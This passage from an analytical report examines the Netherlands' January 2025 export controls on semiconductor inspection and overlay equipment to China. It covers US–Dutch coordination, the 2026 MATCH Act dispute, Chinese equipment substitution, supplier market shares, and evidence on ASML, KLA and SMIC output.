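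The wording and timing of the Dutch controls suggest American influence. Two governments are very unlikely to have independently chosen an electron-beam resolution of 1.65 nm and a switching time of 25 milliseconds within six weeks of each other. On 3 December 2024, van Gerven (2024) reported in *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown* that the new US rule exempted ASML and ASM International, a Dutch maker of deposition machines. He added that this could change if the Dutch government again adopted the same rules, which it did the following month.

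The matching text is evidence that the two governments coordinated, but not necessarily that one pressured the other. Their officials could have worked out the thresholds together before either government published them. The Dutch also departed from the American controls by leaving out several items and requiring a licence for all destinations outside the EU.

Another explanation is that the Netherlands adopted the controls to keep control of licensing. The September 2024 amendment set a precedent by moving the licensing of two ASML immersion scanners from Washington to The Hague. The United States had claimed control over these scanners even if they contained only a tiny share of American parts, but made an exception for countries that had the equipment on their own control lists. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security updated its footnote on these countries, which already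 included Japan, to record that the Netherlands had also added the equipment to its list.

The legal position was different for inspection machines, because the Netherlands already had its exclusion. But the bureau had granted the exclusion partly because the governments concerned could control the equipment themselves. If the Netherlands had left these machines uncontrolled, American officials would have had a good reason to reconsider the exclusion, and they can change the list of countries with a new rule. In January 2025 the bureau also gave itself the power to notify individual companies that their foreign-made goods come under a foreign direct product rule and need a licence.

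This explanation seems the most convincing because it accounts for both the close copying and the timing, but the evidence is circumstantial. It is also compatible with the others, since a Dutch minister could believe the machines pose a security risk, know that the US government wants them controlled, and prefer that Dutch officials handle the applications.

### The MATCH Act and the limits of Dutch cooperation

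The dispute over autonomy became much more open in 2026, when members of both parties in Congress backed the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. The bill would give allies a deadline to tighten their controls on China and would impose American restrictions on their equipment if they missed it. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* gives the deadline as 150 days. An exemption like the one the Netherlands has now would then depend on how closely Dutch policy followed American policy.

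The bill mainly targets lithography. It would cover DUV immersion scanners and support for machines that Chinese factories already own. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes a ban on selling and servicing chip machines in China. That would go well beyond the January 2025 order, which requires licences instead of banning sales and has no entry for servicing.

Dutch ministers have lobbied against the bill for months. In June, cabinet members were in Washington to discuss it for the second time in a short period, and NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as mainly irritated after talks with his American counterpart. By November the government had formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and the economic risks for ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act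 over ASML export controls*, 2026). It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales in China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

Sjoerdsma took the same position on 26 November, telling the Dutch parliament that the government opposed the bill's extraterritorial reach and was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop it. If Congress passes it anyway, the Netherlands will ask Washington not to enforce it and will work with the EU to limit the damage, possibly through countermeasures. He objected to American control over Dutch exports, which a government can do while supporting strict controls of its own. This fits the idea that the January 2025 order was partly meant to keep decisions about those exports with the Dutch government.

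These statements come from *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes 'America First' tech* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Bloomberg and Reuters. It also quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, who accuses Washington of placing its own authority above other countries' sovereignty. Zhou was commenting on the American bill, so the article is not an official Chinese response to the January 2025 order. In it, Chinese state media present the Netherlands as a victim of American policy, although the Dutch government has itself required licences for more and more equipment since 2023.

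Sjoerdsma was due back in Washington in the week of 7 December 2026 for a last-minute attempt to stop the MATCH Act, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026).

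## Whether the controls limit China's production of advanced chips

The January 2025 order can limit China's production of advanced chips only if four premises hold:

1. Chinese factories need machines that meet the Dutch thresholds to make advanced chips in quantity.
2. Chinese suppliers cannot yet replace these machines.
3. Other foreign suppliers cannot freely sell equivalents to the same factories.
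4. The Dutch government refuses some licences, or attaches conditions that matter.

The evidence is strongest on Chinese suppliers. It is weakest on licensing, because the Dutch government publishes almost nothing about its decisions.

### Making do with older or slower machines

Leading factories need inspection machines well beyond the Dutch limit of 21 nm. But China's best factories are behind the leading edge, and they have already worked around one missing machine. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, sold 7 nm-generation chips in 2022 without an EUV scanner by exposing the critical layers several times with DUV immersion scanners. This doesn't prove that SMIC could also do without good inspection machines, because no Dutch rule restricted those in 2022.

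A factory using an inspection machine just outside the limit could miss many defects, even if the machine is only modestly less sensitive than a controlled one. A common assumption in yield modelling is that the number of defects above a given size is inversely proportional to the square of that size. On that assumption, a machine that finds everything down to 30 nm would find (21/30)², or about half, of the defects that a 21 nm machine finds. A 10 nm machine would find more than four times as many as the 21 nm machine. Real machines have no such sharp cut-offs, however, and many small defects are harmless.

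The accuracy limit for overlay machines may matter less. Suppose everything except measurement contributes 2.5 nm of overlay error, and the measurement error is independent of the rest. The total error is then √(2.5² + 0.5²), or 2.55 nm, with a machine accurate to 0.5 nm, and 2.69 nm with one accurate to only 1 nm. A chipmaker would notice the difference but could probably tolerate it.

Speed is the easiest capability to replace. A factory can buy several slow overlay machines instead of one fast one, or measure fewer wafers. It can also inspect known weak spots with an electron-beam machine that is just below the Dutch thresholds.

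The order therefore seems more likely to raise the cost of advanced chips than to prevent anyone from making them, though that cost could be large. The American Enterprise Institute cites yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5 nm process and costs 40–50% above those of TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, which it attributes to the repeated exposures. More exposures also require more overlay control and create more chances for defects, so poor measurement would make the problem worse. No public figure separates the effect of poor measurement from that of the repeated exposures.

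### Chinese replacements

China is replacing foreign equipment quickly, but more slowly in inspection than elsewhere. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts the overall share of domestic equipment at 8% in 2021 and 23.2% in 2025, and forecasts 39% for 2030. TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) reports a higher figure from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, which found that the domestic share of equipment used in China rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, against a target of 30%. The two organisations probably count different things, and the association represents the industry that was supposed to meet the target.

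Neither figure is specific to metrology and inspection. Yole Group describes "rapid substitution" in etching, deposition and polishing, but only steady progress in metrology and inspection. In a separate summary, Yole writes that the high-end machines still come from foreign suppliers. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) lists high-end metrology and lithography among the areas where the gap still constrains China. The South Korean newspaper The Financial News (2026) also reports a significant gap in advanced metrology and inspection.

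CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared suppliers' market shares in 2019 and 2024. Chinese companies gained share in six categories of equipment, from polishing to testing, but not in metrology and inspection. CSET warns that market share is a lagging indicator and a poor measure of what a particular company can do. A Chinese machine that works well in trials today may not show up in the sales data for years. However, Yole Group's *+15% in 2025* lists the Chinese inspection company Skyverse among the fast growers of 2025, though from a small base.

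Export controls give Chinese factories a reason to test domestic machines sooner. A factory that can easily buy from KLA or ASML has little reason to try an unproven domestic machine on valuable wafers. If it may lose that access, testing one is a sensible precaution, and it gives the domestic supplier the production data it needs to improve. CSET expects Chinese toolmakers to put some of their new revenue into more advanced products, but they may have less to invest than their sales suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* reports that every major Chinese vendor had record revenue in 2025 but that price competition reduced gross margins.

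Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) quotes Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, as saying that his Chinese rivals in lithography have made little notable progress and lack motivation. He has an interest in reassuring investors, and lithography is harder to copy than most inspection equipment. If Chinese companies lack motivation, one reason may be that Chinese factories can still buy many of ASML's scanners. That would support the argument that tighter controls encourage domestic competitors.

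The order could limit Chinese factories for some years and become much less effective later. The order itself will probably hasten that decline, but nobody has measured by how much, and China was subsidising its toolmakers long before 2025.

### American and Japanese suppliers

The main supplier of these machines is KLA, an American company. Castellano (2026), in *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs*, estimates that KLA has almost three quarters of the world market, while the market research firm Global Market Insights estimates about half. The firm also estimates that the market for electron-beam wafer inspection is much less concentrated.

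| Estimate for 2025 | KLA | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Metrology and inspection (Castellano) | 73.8% | Applied Materials 9.8% |
| Metrology and inspection (Global Market Insights) | over 49% | KLA, Applied Materials, Lasertec, Onto Innovation and ASML together 78.8% |
| Electron-beam wafer inspection (Global Market Insights) | over 12.9% | KLA, Applied Materials, ASML, Hitachi High-Tech and JEOL together 40.8% |

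Castellano puts the whole market at $12.9 billion in 2025 and Yole puts it at more than $18 billion, a gap so large that they must count different machines. None of the estimates gives a separate share for ASML or Hitachi High-Tech, but KLA leads electron-beam inspection with about 13%, so neither company can have a larger share of that field. ASML is a minor supplier overall and one of several in its strongest field.

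American controls cover KLA's machines only for certain Chinese buyers, so KLA still does a lot of business in China. The Henry Fund (2026), a student-run investment fund at the University of Iowa, reports that China provided 33% of KLA's revenue in the fiscal year to June 2025 and that management expects this to fall to around 25%. Many of these sales may be of equipment for making older chips, which the American rules deliberately allow. American officials also approve some sales that require a licence. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that they kept granting licences for equipment for SMIC after putting it on the Entity List in 2020.

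Japan's position is less clear, which matters because Hitachi High-Tech, JEOL and Lasertec are all Japanese. The Japanese, Dutch and American governments reportedly reached an informal agreement on chipmaking equipment in January 2023, and that July Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of equipment. But the only inspection equipment on its original list was for EUV masks, Lasertec's speciality, not for patterned wafers. If Japan has not added an equivalent to the Dutch entries, a Chinese factory that cannot buy an electron-beam machine from ASML could try Hitachi High-Tech instead. American law would not normally prevent that sale, because machines shipped from Japan are covered by the same country exclusion as Dutch ones.

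The same House committee found similar gaps in the rules for other equipment. Inconsistent American, Japanese and Dutch rules had allowed foreign toolmakers to sell to Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*, which carries a Reuters report. The committee wanted broader bans, so it had a reason to stress the inconsistencies, but the rules do differ.

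### What happens to Dutch licence applications

Nobody outside the government and the companies concerned knows how many licences the Netherlands has granted or refused for inspection and overlay machines. In January 2025 the foreign ministry told Reuters that it is required to disclose licences for sensitive goods on the EU list, but not for those on the Dutch list. The ministry argued that people could easily trace such figures to specific companies, according to The Edge Malaysia. This is plausible because so few companies export the equipment. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX criticised the secrecy, arguing that disclosure helps prevent conflict by letting others judge a country's military capabilities accurately.

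The figures that parliament and outside experts rely on leave out a large part of the trade. The government reported €253 million in dual-use exports to China in 2023, which made China the sixth-largest destination. Reuters calculated that China would have ranked first if the figures had included ASML's sales of machines on the Dutch list.

The ministry can keep withholding licence figures for inspection and overlay equipment as long as those entries stay on the national list. By its own reasoning, it should now disclose the figures for the immersion scanners that moved to the EU list in November 2025.

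The government's earlier forecasts of how many companies would apply do not show how it decided their applications. Even a published count of refusals could understate the controls' effect, because a company that gets a discouraging answer to a *sondage* (a trial application) may never file a real one.

The evidence is better for lithography. *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (ASML, 2024) disclosed that the government had partly revoked a licence for two of ASML's advanced immersion scanners, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. A month later Geoffrey van Leeuwen, then the trade minister, told parliament that licensing decisions focus on "the risk of undesirable end use". He also wrote that China was seeking Dutch lithography expertise to make its military development more self-sufficient, Toby Sterling of Reuters reported.

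So the Dutch government is willing to stop sales to China. But its policy on scanners is a poor guide to its policy on inspection machines, because ASML has almost no competition in scanners, while a customer refused an inspection machine might buy from a Japanese supplier instead. The public record is consistent with the government either refusing every sale to advanced Chinese factories or approving nearly all of them.

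### ASML's sales

On 2 December 2024 ASML (2024) said it was still assessing the new American rule but did not expect it to change its long-term scenarios for chip demand. According to van Gerven, in January the company expected "no additional impact" from the Dutch version. These statements suggest that the controls would cost ASML little. They are weaker evidence about the effect on China, because ASML said its scenarios are based on global demand for wafers, not on where customers are. If a Chinese factory cancelled an expansion and a South Korean factory expanded instead, ASML's scenario could stay the same even though the controls had limited China's production.

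ASML's *Financial performance*, from its 2025 annual report, shows no obvious damage to the company's sales. They grew by €4.4 billion to €32.7 billion, and metrology and inspection accounted for about €0.2 billion of the growth, although the Dutch licence requirement applied for nine months of the year. According to its *Strategic report*, ASML sold 535 systems in 2025, of which 327 were for lithography, which leaves 208 for metrology and inspection. The company also wrote that its DUV business in China was stronger than it had expected.

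None of this isolates the effect of the order. ASML doesn't break down its sales in each country by type of machine, so its inspection sales in China could have fallen while those in Taiwan or South Korea rose. Lithography also makes up most of the total. If the order had cost ASML €100 million in inspection sales, that would be 0.3% of its 2025 revenue, and its metrology and inspection sales would still have grown.

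The 2026 figures are even harder to interpret, because demand is so strong that ASML may soon find other buyers for machines it can't sell in China. 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026) reports that ASML now expects sales of €44–45 billion, about 36% more than in 2025, and that customers expect shortages until at least 2028.

Stockpiling also distorts comparisons with earlier years, because lower sales in 2025 could simply mean that customers had bought early. China accounted for 36% of ASML's revenue in 2024, or about €10 billion, according to House committee figures reported in Caixin Global's *US house panel urges tighter curbs on chip equipment exports to China* (2025). The American Enterprise Institute argues that slow Dutch action gave Chinese companies two years to buy equipment before the rules tightened. It wrongly dates the inspection controls to September 2024.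 They began in April 2025, so companies had even longer to buy those machines.

Other rules changed at about the same time. Dutch licences replaced American ones for two older immersion scanners in September 2024, and the United States expanded its controls in December 2024 and January 2025.

KLA should be a better test than ASML, because metrology and inspection is its main business. opencapital.sh's *China — Revenue*, which compiles figures from company filings, gives these quarterly revenues from China:

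| Quarter ending | KLA's revenue from China |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | $1.09 billion |
| March 2025 | $0.79 billion |
| September 2025 | $1.27 billion |
| March 2026 | $0.83 billion |

KLA's sales fell 27% after the December 2024 US rule, but six months later they were higher than before the rule. The rule may not have caused the fall, because a few large orders can change a quarter's sales by this much. The Dutch order affects a much smaller business.

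### China's output in 2026

China's chipmakers are doing well, but mostly with older chips. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC had its first $3 billion quarter in the spring of 2026 and used 93.7% of its capacity. Revenue rose to $3.19 billion in the third quarter. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites industry observers who call China's shift to domestic chips irreversible. Hsiao concludes more narrowly from the industry's first-half results that Chinese factories can make money on mature chips, largely by selling to Chinese customers.

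The controls also have not stopped SMIC from improving its advanced process. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, SMIC's newest 7 nm-class process. The processor packs transistors more densely than before but is significantly less efficient than its foreign competitors. A teardown of a finished chip cannot show how many defective chips SMIC discarded.

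Quantity seems to be the bigger problem. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that SMIC's limited capacity is a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than chip design. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* reports that Huawei has secured 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity for 2026 and the AI chip designer Cambricon 11%, which leaves less than half for everyone else. The American think tank IAPS, in its explainer *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, expects China to make only 1–2% as many AI chips in 2026 as American companies do, and the American Enterprise Institute gives the same range for capacity.

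Good inspection machines help engineers raise yield, which matters a great deal when capacity is this scarce. An increase from 20% to 40% would give SMIC twice as many working chips from the same wafers.

The American Enterprise Institute's own estimates suggest that scanners are not the only limit. It estimates that the roughly 90 immersion scanners Chinese companies bought in 2024 could process several million 7 nm-class wafers, and it reports that Huawei wants 1.6 million processor dies in 2026. If a wafer holds 80 large chips and only 20% of them work, Huawei would need about 100,000 wafers. Many of the scanners surely make memory or older chips instead, and the institute names memory and packaging as separate bottlenecks for AI chips. Still, the estimated scanner capacity is so far above 100,000 wafers that yield and other equipment could also limit production. Neither the institute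 nor IAPS tried to measure how much of China's shortfall comes from inspection.

### A small order or a closed gap

ASML's small market share and its calm statements to investors support the view that the order was too minor to matter. Chinese factories also still have the machines they bought before April 2025. The order doesn't stop Dutch engineers from servicing those machines, and it probably doesn't cover spare parts. Its effect should therefore appear mainly when factories need new machines to expand or move to a finer process, and that could take years.

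The main reply is that one uncontrolled supplier can weaken a joint set of controls. A factory that cannot buy from KLA has more reason to buy from ASML, so ASML's past market share understates what it could have sold without controls. The Dutch government (2025) repeated its related argument about buyers combining technology from several countries in a letter to parliament that May. There was also a gap to close, because neither the Dutch nor the US government normally required a licence for Dutch sales of these machines to Footnote 5 factories in the first three months of 2025.

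This reply explains well why the Netherlands would control such a small business, but it doesn't show that the order has reduced China's output. The argument also depends on Japan's policy. ASML is most likely to be a useful alternative to KLA in electron-beam inspection, where two of the other leading suppliers, Hitachi High-Tech and JEOL, are Japanese. If Japan restricts their sales to the same factories, the Dutch order removes one of the last good foreign sources. If it doesn't, the order may mostly shift sales from ASML to Japanese suppliers.
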